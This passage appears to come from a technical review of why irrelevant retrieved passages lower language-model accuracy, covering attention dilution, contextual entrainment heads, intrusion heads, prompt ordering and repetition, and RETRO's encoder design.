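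Neutral filler had almost no effect on four of the five models, which kept an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00 in prompts of up to 4,000 tokens. The fifth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model Liu tested most thoroughly at long lengths, stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. When competing statements replaced the filler, its accuracy was only 0.11 to 0.21 in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

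Those low scores need careful interpretation. Liu picked the nouns at random from a list of 51, so in a long prompt some of the competing statements give the river a different code. A 32,000-token prompt contains about 50 of these rival codes, and nothing in the set-up marks the right one, so even a perfect reader would have to guess.

Liu found that nearly all the damage came from such rivals. The table gives the average loss in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. Loss here is the logarithm of how many times less probable the right code becomes, so a loss of 0.7 means its probability has halved and a loss of 2.3 means it has fallen to a tenth. The last two columns show how much of the variation in loss is predictable from attention on the right sentence and from prompt length.

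| Model | Loss, no rival code | Loss, at least one rival | Variance explained by attention | Variance explained by log length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 1.81 | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.02 | 2.24 | 58% | 5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.02 | 1.38 | 41% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.06 | 2.80 | 35% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | 3.24 | 45% | 8% |

Accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00 without a rival, even though the prompts were full of sentences in the same form, and between 0.25 and 0.52 with at least one. Competing statements about *other* nouns are more like the passage on Robert Todd Lincoln, where a careful reader can still tell that the date belongs to someone else. When Liu deliberately added up to five of these, their number explained less than 0.3% of the variance in loss. We can't tell from Liu's data whether larger numbers of them do more harm, because every competing prompt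 of 4,096 tokens or more also contained a rival code. Claude's errors among 300 records in the same format suggest that larger numbers might.

Liu measured attention in the eight heads in each model that attended most to the right sentence when nothing surrounded it. In the short prompt, the sentence received 0.51 to 0.77 of these heads' attention, depending on the model. With competing statements, it received 0.17 to 0.31. Across 126,473 trials, this attention weight explained 35 to 58% of the variance in loss, while the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8%. Moderate dilution did little harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the loss stayed close to zero until the weight had dropped to about 0.35, roughly half its normal value, and then rose steeply.

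Liu calls this evidence "predictive, not causal", because the experiment never changed the attention weights directly. A rival code takes attention from the right sentence and also makes the question ambiguous, and either effect could lower the probability of the right code. In prompts without a rival, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variance, although there was much less loss to explain.

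### Filler that the model can't see

Liu's argument was partly a reply to Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), who reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted filler between the question and the information needed to answer it, using problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%.

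Du and colleagues then hid the filler. The heads could attend only to the information and the question, as in the short prompt, but the question kept the position number it would have had after the filler. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama lost 21.1 points on the multiple-choice questions and 50 on adding up three numbers from a list. Mistral-7B-Instruct lost between 7.9 and 34 points, depending on the task. Dilution can't be the reason, since hidden tokens add nothing to the softmax denominator. They link the loss to positions, which models learn to handle unevenly during training.

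Liu repeated the multiple-choice test with two other models and also found losses, of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 hidden tokens. But when Liu applied the same method to the secret codes, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell 46 points with 32,000 tokens of hidden neutral filler and did not fall when the same filler was visible. According to Liu, hiding the filler creates a gap in the position numbers that never occurs in training, so the test measures the effect of the gap rather than of length. This seems right for finding a fact, since the visible filler did no harm there.

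Du and colleagues also ran a test without hidden tokens, using a layout closer to prepending. They put tens of thousands of spaces before the information and the question, which stayed next to each other at the end. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. However, spaces may not be neutral either. When Liu padded multiple-choice questions to 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 59.1% to 36.0% with spaces, but only to 57.5% with neutral text. Liu didn't test visible neutral text beyond 4,000 tokens on these questions, and accepts that length may hurt reasoning even if it doesn't hurt the ability to find a fact.

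### When attention is on the right token

Gao and colleagues tested whether restoring attention to the answer passage would improve accuracy. They divided all attention scores by 0.9, which increases the margin by which the answer passage outscores everything else. Accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They suggest that the rest of the model had learned to work with unaltered scores.

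Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, found that sharper attention can be nearly useless even where it does no harm. Gong gave 15 models, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a list of letters and asked whether each letter matched the one a set number of places earlier. When a model missed a match, its most important heads had usually attended to the right letter, and had attended elsewhere in only 7 to 16% of misses, depending on the distance. When a model reported a match that wasn't there, the heads had mostly attended to a neighbouring letter, but the model still contained other information that this letter was in the wrong place.

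Gong then compared how much two remedies improved the model's sensitivity. This measure is 0 at chance and was 2.57 for the median model on the easiest version of the task. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads added 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of every letter except the right one added 0.60. So information from competing text can enter through many heads and still affect the answer after the main heads have found the right place.

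*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that, in simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant material added, models put far more attention on that material when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. Misplaced attention may have caused the errors, but this result doesn't prove it, because a model that has started on a wrong calculation will also attend more to the numbers in it.

### One short passage

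Length alone is a weak explanation for harm from a single retrieved passage. The passages in the HellaSwag experiment had 64 tokens, and Qwen2.5-1.5B found its fact among 500 times as much neutral text. The smallest amount of hidden filler Du and colleagues tried, 3,750 tokens, lowered scores by only 1.7 to 11.3 points. A short passage also creates no gap in the positions. If length were to blame, the harm should have been greater when Singh and colleagues filled a 4,096-token window with retrieved text, but their models did not collapse. In the worked example, that much text would cut the question's share of attention to about 0.10 even if every added token scored 0.

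Competition for attention better explains the drop in accuracy. A search system picks passages because they resemble the question, so it tends to return hard distractors rather than neutral filler. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, a token from a hard distractor can be hundreds of times more harmful than a token of filler.

Yet one hard distractor still takes little attention. If the HellaSwag description outscored the passage by 2 to 3 points, as the answer passage outscored hard distractors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 60-token description would keep 0.87 to 0.95 of the attention the two share. For the description's share to fall to 0.05, the passage's tokens would have to score about 3 points *higher* than the description's. This could happen in a base model that has never learned to treat a passage as background, but nobody seems to have measured it.

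It is also uncertain how well these findings carry over to HellaSwag. Most of the tests above measure whether a model can find a fact in its prompt, and a model that loses track of the sentence with the code has no other source for the answer. In HellaSwag, the information needed to choose an ending is spread over the whole description, and a model that loses track of the description can still do well from the endings alone, as Hoffmann and colleagues found.

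## How words in the passage push the correct answer down

A passage can lower the probability of the correct answer in two ways. It can make its own words more likely, which leaves less probability for all the others, or it can directly lower the correct answer's logit. Researchers have measured both effects in base models, and different attention heads seem to be involved in each. Attention weights show only how much information the model takes from the passage, not how that information affects the answer.

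### Words already in the prompt become more likely

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models give a higher logit to words that have appeared earlier in the prompt, even random ones. They call this contextual entrainment. Their tests use simple facts, such as countries and their capitals, and put a short text before a question or an unfinished sentence. For "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the added text could be:

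- *Related*, a true fact of the same kind: "On the inside, bananas are white."
- *Irrelevant*, a true fact of another kind: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- *Random*, a single word: "Promotion".
- *Counterfactual*, a false fact of the same kind: "On the inside, bananas are green."

The experiment compared the logits of the right word (orange) and the distracting word (white, Ottawa or Promotion) with and without the added text. The distracting word's logit rose in all five models (GPT-2 XL, two sizes of Llama 2, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B), and its probability often rose by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. The table gives averages for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

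| Added text | Right word's logit | Right word's probability | Distracting word's logit | Distracting word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | +0.75 | 39% → 47% | +4.08 | 0.48% → 3% |
| Irrelevant fact | −1.23 | 38% → 35% | +4.92 | 0.008% → 0.25% |
| Random word | −1.17 | 38% → 34% | +4.01 | 0.03% → 0.35% |

Even after a 30-fold rise, the word from an irrelevant fact has a probability of only 0.25%, so it will almost never be the model's answer. Its gain is also far too small to explain the right word's loss of three percentage points. Other words in the added text will have gained too, but something else is probably also lowering the right word's probability.

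Related facts made the right word *more* likely, even though they didn't contain it. Niu and colleagues suggest that these facts clarify the question. Llama's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but adding a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia moved "Spanish" to the top.

The logits in the table also make the harm look worse than it is, because a fall shared equally by all the candidates doesn't change which one ranks highest. If a word has a probability of 38% and only its own logit falls by 1.23, its probability drops to 15%. The average probability fell only to 35%, so the logits of the right word's main rivals must have fallen too.

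### Copying with and without a cue

Contextual entrainment resembles induction, a copying behavior found earlier in language models. In induction, a model that has seen one token followed by another predicts the second when the first appears again. After a passage about Robert Todd Lincoln, the words "Robert Todd" in the question are a cue that makes the model likely to copy "Lincoln" next.

Entrainment can raise a word's logit without such a cue. Nothing came before the word "Promotion" that could appear again later, yet its logit rose about as much as that of a word from a related fact. In the prompt about Abraham Lincoln's birth, entrainment would raise the logits of "August" and "1843" just because they are in the passage.

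*The Intrusion Pathway* calls copying without a cue "parroting", and tests whether the same heads copy both with and without a cue. The researchers took ten copying heads in each of five base models and changed the word before the one to be copied, so that the cue no longer matched. The heads kept 7 to 26% of their push towards the copied word, compared with −1 to 4% for heads selected for induction. So these heads do copy without a cue, but most of their copying depends on one.

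This complicates some of the experiments on entrainment. When the sentence about white bananas comes before the question about mangoes, the word "are" appears just before "white" and again at the end of the prompt. The related and counterfactual prompts can therefore trigger induction as well as entrainment, so the random word is a better test of entrainment alone.

### Switching off the heads that copy

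To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch that could set its output to zero. They trained the switches to raise the right word's logit relative to the distracting word's while turning off as few heads as possible. A separate search for each of 15 relations selected 30 to 110 heads, about 3 to 10% of the total. They call these entrainment heads.

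For capitals, it selected 36 heads. In one test prompt, a statement that the capital of Germany is Moscow comes before a question about the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the model's predictions, and fell to 53rd and 68th when the heads were switched off. Across all the test prompts on capitals, the right word's average lead over the distracting word was 10.8 without added text and 7.7 with it. Switching off the heads raised the lead to 13.2, more than undoing the text's effect.

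However, the model ranked the right capital first on every one of these prompts, with the heads on or off, so the experiment couldn't show that stopping the copying corrects wrong answers. It does show that a small set of heads controls much of the copying.

The heads also have other functions. Niu and colleagues report only small losses on other relations when they count an answer as right if it is among the model's top three. When only the top choice counts, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 54.5% on identifying the country a landmark is in, but rose from 37.0% to 60.3% on the languages of countries. The researchers consider the top choice unreliable because some questions have several good answers.

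### Do the same heads act on every relation?

The search for entrainment heads selects different heads each time it is run, even on the same relation. Five further runs on capitals selected 60 to 96 heads each. For any two runs, the heads selected by both made up 32 to 55% of those selected by either, far above the 3 to 5% expected by chance. Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the relation because each relation produced a different set. But the overlap between runs is low enough that two relations could produce different sets even if the model used the same heads for both.

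*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) tested this on 19 relations, again in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts put a true fact before a parallel question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". Zheng and Shi kept the prompts where the model preferred the right answer without the added fact, and where adding the fact reduced that answer's lead over the distracting word by at least 0.5. The average reduction was 3.9.

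They searched for a set of 80 heads on each relation separately, and for one set of 80 on a mixture of relations. On average, the mixed set shared 33 heads with a single relation's set, where chance would give about 6. Of its 80 heads, 75 appeared in at least one single-relation set. Switching off the mixed set raised the right answer's lead by 1.46 times the amount the added fact had taken away, compared with 1.40 times for the relation's own set. Switching off the mixed set also did less harm on questions without added text. The right answer was among the top three for 84.1% of these questions, against 82.9% for the unaltered model and 78.5% on average with a single-relation set switched off.

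A set of heads works best on its own relation, and somewhat better on similar relations than on unrelated ones. But most of the effect comes from heads that many relations share. Zheng and Shi found the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Setting a head's output to zero is a crude test because it also removes anything useful the head does. In a gentler test, Zheng and Shi replaced the heads' outputs at the answer position with those from the same question without the added fact. This recovered 60% of the lost lead. However, their prompts all contain an induction cue (the word "is" comes before "Tokyo" and again at the end), so some of the shared heads may be copying by induction.

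### Whole sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on whole sentences. They scored each sentence by its average log-probability per token, much as evaluators score the endings in a multiple-choice test. For a typical prompt, "Paris is part of France. Which country is Tokyo in?", they measured how much more likely "Paris is part of France." becomes as the reply. The average rise across six models from three families was 2.02 per token, which makes each token about 7.5 times as probable. The rise tends to be smaller in larger models.

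Accuracy fell sharply in base models when one short, true sentence about something else came before the question. Gemma-2-9B fell from 57.0% to 7.6%, Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 44.7%, and Mistral-7B from 67.4% to 54.4%. Gemma's drop was about as large as the 8.3B GPT model's on HellaSwag. The instruction-tuned versions of the three models lost at most 6.6 points.

Tests with heads switched off suggest that copying is not the main cause of the lost accuracy. Liu and Chu identified heads linked to entrainment for each of 16 relations. Between 2 and 4% of all heads were shared by at least half of the relations. Switching off these shared heads roughly halved entrainment, from 2.02 to 1.11, and switching off each relation's own heads nearly eliminated it, leaving 0.05. But accuracy recovered much less. The base version of Gemma scored 61.5% without the added sentence and 7.8% with it. With the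 sentence present, accuracy rose only to 9.3% when the shared heads were off and 9.5% when each relation's own heads were off, compared with 10.4% when random heads were off. Averaged over the six models, switching off the shared heads recovered 3.8 of the 16.8 points lost.

So the added sentence must do something besides make its own words more likely. The prompt's layout may be part of the problem. Niu and colleagues found that a related fact helped, but most of their prompts end mid-sentence, where the next word has to be the answer. Liu and Chu end theirs with a question, and when a statement comes before the question, a base model may continue with something other than an answer.

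### Why "Berlin" loses support

*The Intrusion Pathway* examines the fall in the right answer's logit, which copying does not explain. Its main example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is".

| Text placed in front | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
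| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A sentence about computers did nearly as much damage as a false answer to the question. The sentence names no city, so "Berlin" can't have dropped because the text suggested a different one.

This example is more extreme than the average. The next table shows the average changes across many facts for irrelevant sentences of about 12 tokens and irrelevant Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100. It also shows the change in the right answer's lead over its closest rival, because the model answers correctly only when that lead is positive.

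| Model | Sentence: logit | Sentence: lead | Paragraph: logit | Paragraph: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

When the passage is a short sentence, most of the drop in the correct answer's logit in Llama and Mistral is matched by a drop in the closest rival's, as the probabilities from Niu and colleagues suggested. Paragraphs lower the correct answer more relative to that rival, and the drop in the correct answer's logit levels off at about 50 tokens. The passages in the HellaSwag experiment had 64 tokens, long enough for the full effect.

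### Following the text through the model

At each position, a model keeps a list of numbers, here called the state, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from other positions, while components called MLPs work on one position at a time. The model computes the logits for the next word from the final state at the last position, which in the example is the word "is".

When the sentence about computers comes first, the MLPs still add associated facts at the word "Germany", almost exactly as they do without it. They also add associations at the word "Computers", so the model's representation of the prompt now contains information about both.

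Copying heads then carry words such as "Computers" to the last position, which promotes those words but barely affects "Berlin". Stopping eight copying heads from taking information from the irrelevant text changed the right answer's logit by between −0.01 and +0.11, depending on the model.

Another group of heads, in the middle layers, picks out likely answers in the text. These heads put only about 1% of their attention on unrelated text, compared with 19 to 27% on the right answer when the text stated it.

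The researchers then ranked all heads by a score that combines how much a head attends to the irrelevant text with how much its support for the right answer falls. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. In Llama, 17 of the top 20 are in the last third of the layers.

The central finding is that adding text lowers the attention heads' support for the right answer, such as "Berlin", mainly by reducing the support they get from the question. This comes from splitting each head's output into what it takes from the added text and what it takes from everything else. In GPT-2 XL, the heads' support for the right answer fell by 2.95, on a scale that isn't comparable with the final logits. Only 0.04 of this drop came from what the heads took from the added text itself, while the words for the relation ("capital of") accounted for 1.41, the subject ("Germany") for 1.08 and the last position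 for 0.37.

The pattern is clearest in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. The heads' support fell by only 0.06 in Llama and 0.07 in Mistral on a similar scale, so there is a much smaller drop to explain in those models.

The researchers also compared the irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same length. The irrelevant text promoted words such as "Computers" more than the filler did, but the filler also weakened the question's contribution, causing much of the same loss of support for the right answer. This fits attention dilution, which any added text causes, better than an effect of what the irrelevant text is about.

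None of the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals is among Llama's top 20 intrusion heads. This is weak evidence that the two groups differ, because two random sets of these sizes would share no head about half the time. The heads' locations are better evidence, since only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads are in the last third of the layers.

### Repairing the damage

The researchers then tried to restore lost accuracy on four tasks, using four base models of about 7 billion parameters each. GSM-DC inserts irrelevant steps into arithmetic problems, and GSM-IC inserts one irrelevant sentence. HotpotQA pairs each question with two helpful Wikipedia passages and adds unhelpful ones. PubMedQA does the same with abstracts of medical papers. The table gives the share of lost accuracy that each repair recovered.

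| Repair | GSM-DC | GSM-IC | HotpotQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean state restored | 96.7% | 108.8% | 85.5% | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| Ten heads blocked | 57.3% | 58.5% | 48.5% | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Twenty heads blocked | 28.8% | 27.8% | 29.5% | 35.9% | 30.5% |

To restore the clean state, the researchers ran each question without the distracting text and saved the state at the last position. They then ran the question with the text, inserting the saved state at every step of the answer. This recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because, in three of the models, they replaced the state just before layer 30, with only two of the 32 layers left. By then, the model has nearly finished computing the next word, so the repair comes close to copying the answer from the clean run.

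Blocking ten heads is a more informative test, because it uses nothing from a clean run. The researchers chose the ten highest-scoring intrusion heads, excluding any that also retrieve useful information, and blocked their attention from the last position to the context. The blocked share of attention moves to the rest of the prompt. If a head was giving 0.25 of its attention to the context, blocking it multiplies every other weight by 1/0.75, or 1.33, which increases the question's contribution. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA was 68% with the two helpful passages, fell to 18% when the researchers added eight unhelpful ones, and rose to 47% with the ten heads blocked. Blocking twenty heads, including some that retrieve useful information, recovered less accuracy.

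When the researchers repeated the ranking on each task, at least nine of the top ten heads matched those from the simple facts.

There are two reasons for caution about the 57% average. For PubMedQA, the paper gives 63.3% in one place and 45.3% in another, and the lower figure would bring the average down to about 52%. The second, more puzzling reason is that the ten-head block does almost nothing on simple facts. In Llama, an irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45, and the block raised it by only about 0.01. The block may work on longer tasks for reasons that the experiments on single facts don't capture.

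Accuracy on these tasks also collapsed only with a lot of distracting text. Two unhelpful passages on HotpotQA changed the four models' scores by between −10 and +2 points. One irrelevant abstract on PubMedQA lowered three models' scores by 4 to 8 points and raised Pythia's by 4.

### Does the model attend too much to the passage?

In the simplest version of Wang and colleagues' conjecture, the last position, where the answer appears, takes too much information directly from the passage. If so, preventing this should restore the correct answer.

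*The Intrusion Pathway* reports this test for all heads in the middle third of the layers. Blocking their attention from the last position to the added text raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17. But replacing the same heads' outputs at the last position with those from a clean run recovered 41 to 90% of the loss in every model except Qwen. So these heads pass on the added text's effect, but they mostly don't pick it up by attending to that text.

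Earlier layers at the last position also account for little of the damage. Undoing everything the first third of the layers added there recovered at most 12%, again excluding Qwen. The most likely remaining source is the question's words. They come after the passage, so they take in information from it in the early layers, and the middle layers then draw on these altered words. Blocking the last position from attending to the passage comes too late to prevent this.

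*Back to the Question* (2026) found such an indirect route in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. Irrelevant images drew the question's words away from the relevant image. Blocking attention from the question's words to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17 corrected answers that five such images had made wrong. This test used images rather than text passages, and *The Intrusion Pathway* doesn't include the matching test for text.

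The conjecture is therefore partly right at best. A few heads do attend to irrelevant text in a way that lowers accuracy, since blocking ten of them helps. But attending to such text isn't always harmful. *Lost in the Noise* points out that a model may attend to distracting text to identify and ignore it. Gong found that making the most important heads' attention less focused hurt more than sharpening it helped, which suggests that the heads were already close to their best setting. More of the trouble seems to come from how the passage changes the information that the question supplies.

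### Would this bring HellaSwag down to chance?

Nobody has run these tests on HellaSwag. The added texts also differed from retrieved passages. *The Intrusion Pathway* used Wikipedia paragraphs but excluded any that mentioned the subject or the answer, whereas a search system looks for passages that resemble the question. The largest model in the experiments on attention heads had about 9 billion parameters.

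Entrainment could change the ranking of some endings. A 30-fold rise in one word's probability adds 3.4 to an ending's total log-probability, enough to overturn the razor ending's lead of 2.0 in the earlier example. However, the words that rose 30-fold started with a probability of about 1 in 12,000. HellaSwag's endings stay on topic, so many of their words already have a high probability. A word with a probability of 20% would add only 1.6 even if its probability rose to 100%.

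Words in the passage would have to push the correct answer down on nearly every item for accuracy to fall to 25%, but many 64-token passages will share few distinctive words with any of the four endings.

The loss of support from the question can't close the gap either, because models choose endings well above chance even without the description.

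## Where the passage enters the model

In the HellaSwag experiment, the passage came before the description in the same token sequence. A developer could instead put the question first, state it twice, send the passage through a separate encoder, or run the model once for each passage. Each option changes which parts of the text can influence which others.

### What reading from left to right rules out

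Most language models read causally, meaning that the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. If hₜ is the state at position t and x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far, then

hₜ = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

When the passage comes first, the model's states at the passage's tokens are the same whatever question follows. The model processes the text about Robert Todd Lincoln before it reaches the question about Abraham, so it can't yet mark the date as the wrong man's. The question and answer tokens come later and can take in information from the passage.

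Putting the question first reverses this. The passage's tokens can then draw on the question, while the question's states are the same as they would be without a passage. This order would close the indirect route that *The Intrusion Pathway* pointed to, in which irrelevant text alters the states of the question's words. But the answer comes after both, so its tokens can still draw on the passage directly.

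A model may also make little use of a question that comes first. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that in 16 models, asking for a word's last letter before showing the word changed the model's internal states for that word no more than swapping the opening "The word" for "In the word". However, *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) reports that when the question comes before a list, a model marks the matching items as it reads them, which it can't do when the question comes afterwards.

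Text at the front of the prompt may have more influence simply because of its position. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items in any order. Models that process text from left to right tended to start with the first items, while T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions, started anywhere. Training on only the last few items produced a bias toward the end instead, so processing direction alone doesn't determine which positions are favored.

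### Moving the question

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested both orders on 21 left-to-right models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using reading exercises with a passage, a question and four lettered options. They also tested ten of the models on open questions, scored by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.

| Test | Passage first | Question first | No passage |
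|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options, 21 models (accuracy) | 69.3 | 54.5 | about the same as question first |
| Lettered options, Gemini 3 Flash (accuracy) | 87.4 | 75.5 | 66.4 |
| Open questions, one passage (F1) | 61.2 | 49.5 | 17.3 |
| Open questions, five passages (F1) | 39.9 | 24.7 | not reported |

Putting the passage first, as in the HellaSwag experiment, works much better here. The advantage was almost the same in base models (14.7 points) as in their instruction-tuned versions (14.1).

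Ok and Lee attribute the gap to causal reading. When the options come before the passage, their states contain nothing from it, so the model has to compare the options with the passage in a single step at the end. The models could repeat the options word for word about equally well in both orders, so forgetting doesn't explain the gap. Results from other designs fit the causal explanation. The gap was only 2.3 points in Flan-T5, which has a two-way encoder, and close to zero in Dream, which reads in both directions within a block of text. It was over 18 points in FalconMamba, which reads left to right but has no ordinary attention.

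Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy in the question-first order from 54.5% to 62.8%. In the reverse test, Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. This drop is weaker support than it seems, because 42.5% is well below what the models score with no passage. On science questions, the block pushed Qwen2.5-3B down to chance, at 24.5%, compared with 93.3% when the question was placed first. The block must have disrupted more than the model's access to the passage.

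A model can sometimes use the passage even when the question comes first. On open questions, adding one passage in that order raised F1 from 17.3 to 49.5. The final positions can evidently extract an answer from a passage without relying on the question's states.

Every prompt in these tests contained a passage with the answer, so the tests measure how much accuracy is lost by putting the question before a useful passage. They don't measure whether that order keeps a useless passage from lowering accuracy. With a useless passage, scoring about the same as with no passage would be a good result.

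In the little direct evidence available, putting the question before the passage didn't undo the harm. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B answered 19.5% of 200 open questions correctly without retrieval. With retrieved text, it scored lower under all three prompts tested: one told the model to use the text, one allowed it to ignore the text, and one added the text after the question as "reference material". The sample is small, and the third prompt changed the wording as well as the order.

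Order alone can reduce accuracy to chance. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested five models that take both images and text, and four did clearly worse with the question before the image. In that order, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything and scored 50.0% on one set of yes-or-no questions, against 87.1% with the question last. The content was the same in both orders, so the images can't explain the drop. But the order that hurt accuracy here is the opposite of the HellaSwag layout, where the description came last.

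### Stating the question twice

If each order leaves one part of the prompt unable to draw on the other, one remedy is to put the question both before and after the passages. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). In one, models had to find a random code in a list of up to 300 pairs of codes and return the code paired with it. The worst accuracy was 45.6% when the prompt gave the requested code only after the list, but every model was nearly perfect when the prompt gave it both before and after.

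The other task was to answer a question from 10 to 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The extra copy of the question helped slightly when the right passage came first and hurt slightly when it was elsewhere. *Found in the Middle* (2024) also put the question before and after 20 documents, and Vicuna-7B still had trouble with answers in the middle.

A first copy of the question helps more in the code task because a code either matches the requested one or doesn't, so the model can identify the right pair as soon as it reaches it. Hard distractors also match the question, so a match isn't enough to tell them from the right passage. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results. Retrieved passages are much more like the task with hard distractors.

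*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) describes tests of seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in which the entire prompt was repeated, so that every token in the second copy could attend to all of the first. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and lowered it in none. The largest gains came on artificial tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21.3% to 97.3%.

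Repetition helped more on multiple-choice tests when the options came before the question, as expected for models that read left to right. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 combinations, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the rest, probably because such reasoning often starts by restating the question.

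None of these tests used retrieved passages. Leviathan and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Shaier that repeated only the question and found no gain. When a prompt starts with a passage, repeating the whole prompt only lets the model read the passage again, this time after the question. It wouldn't reduce attention dilution, because it doubles both the question's terms and the passage's terms in the softmax formula. If the scores stay the same, so does the split of attention between question and passage.

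Repeating the prompt can help more when a system searches the web by itself, because the question then comes before everything the system retrieves. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked such systems to find the one outdated line in a sheet of facts. Restating the full prompt after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failed checks, or 26%. The rate varied from 4.5% to 57.1% across six model set-ups, and it doesn't account for correct answers that the longer prompt may have spoiled. Restating the prompt puts the question after the retrieved text, as in a passage-first prompt.

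### RETRO's separate encoder

RETRO keeps the retrieved text out of the main sequence. Like an ordinary GPT model, it has a decoder, which reads from left to right and generates text. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the retrieved text takes another path:

1. The system divides the prompt into chunks of 64 tokens. If a question is shorter, it adds padding on the left, so that the question ends exactly where its chunk ends.
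2. It turns that chunk into a vector and fetches the most similar chunks, called neighbours, from the collection.
3. An encoder reads the neighbours in both directions and produces a state for each of their tokens.
4. While the decoder generates the *next* chunk, cross-attention layers compare its positions with the encoder's states and add the information they select.

In step 4, the decoder can consult only the neighbours of the previous chunk, because a chunk's own neighbours would reveal text the decoder hasn't generated yet. A question that fits into one chunk has no previous chunk, so the model processes the question without any retrieved text and uses the neighbours only when it predicts the answer.

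This arrangement should protect against several of the problems described so far, because of where the passage enters the model rather than what the model has learned. Retrieved text can't alter the question's words. It doesn't dilute the decoder's ordinary attention, since cross-attention has its own softmax. And because the text never appears in front of the question, the decoder can't treat it as the document to continue.

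However, an ordinary GPT can't use this route because it has no encoder for neighbours and no cross-attention layers, and newly added ones would have arbitrary weights until they were trained. Wang and colleagues trained them during pretraining, which took 12 to 26% more computing time at the three sizes for which they give figures. Training also teaches the model when the neighbours are useful. RETRO's HellaSwag scores therefore reflect both the route and the training.

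### RETRO++

Sending every passage through a separate encoder hurt RETRO's accuracy on open questions. Wang and colleagues built a variant, RETRO++, that puts the best passage in the decoder's input, before the question, and sends the rest to the encoder. With fine-tuning on the task, RETRO scored 40.9% exact match on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and RETRO++ scored 54.1%. On TriviaQA, they scored 59.9% and 66.7%. Even a plain GPT fine-tuned with a passage in its prompt beat the original RETRO on both datasets.

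Putting the passage in the same sequence as the question is therefore more useful once a model has learned to handle it, probably because the question's words can draw on the passage in every layer. But it doesn't protect the model from bad retrieval, so the decoder in RETRO++ is as exposed to a bad top-ranked passage as GPT is.

Without fine-tuning, RETRO++ answered 25.9% of Natural Questions exactly right, compared with 24.4% for GPT with a passage in its prompt. Both models had the best passage in the prompt, so RETRO++'s pretraining with retrieval and the extra passages in its encoder together added only 1.5 points.

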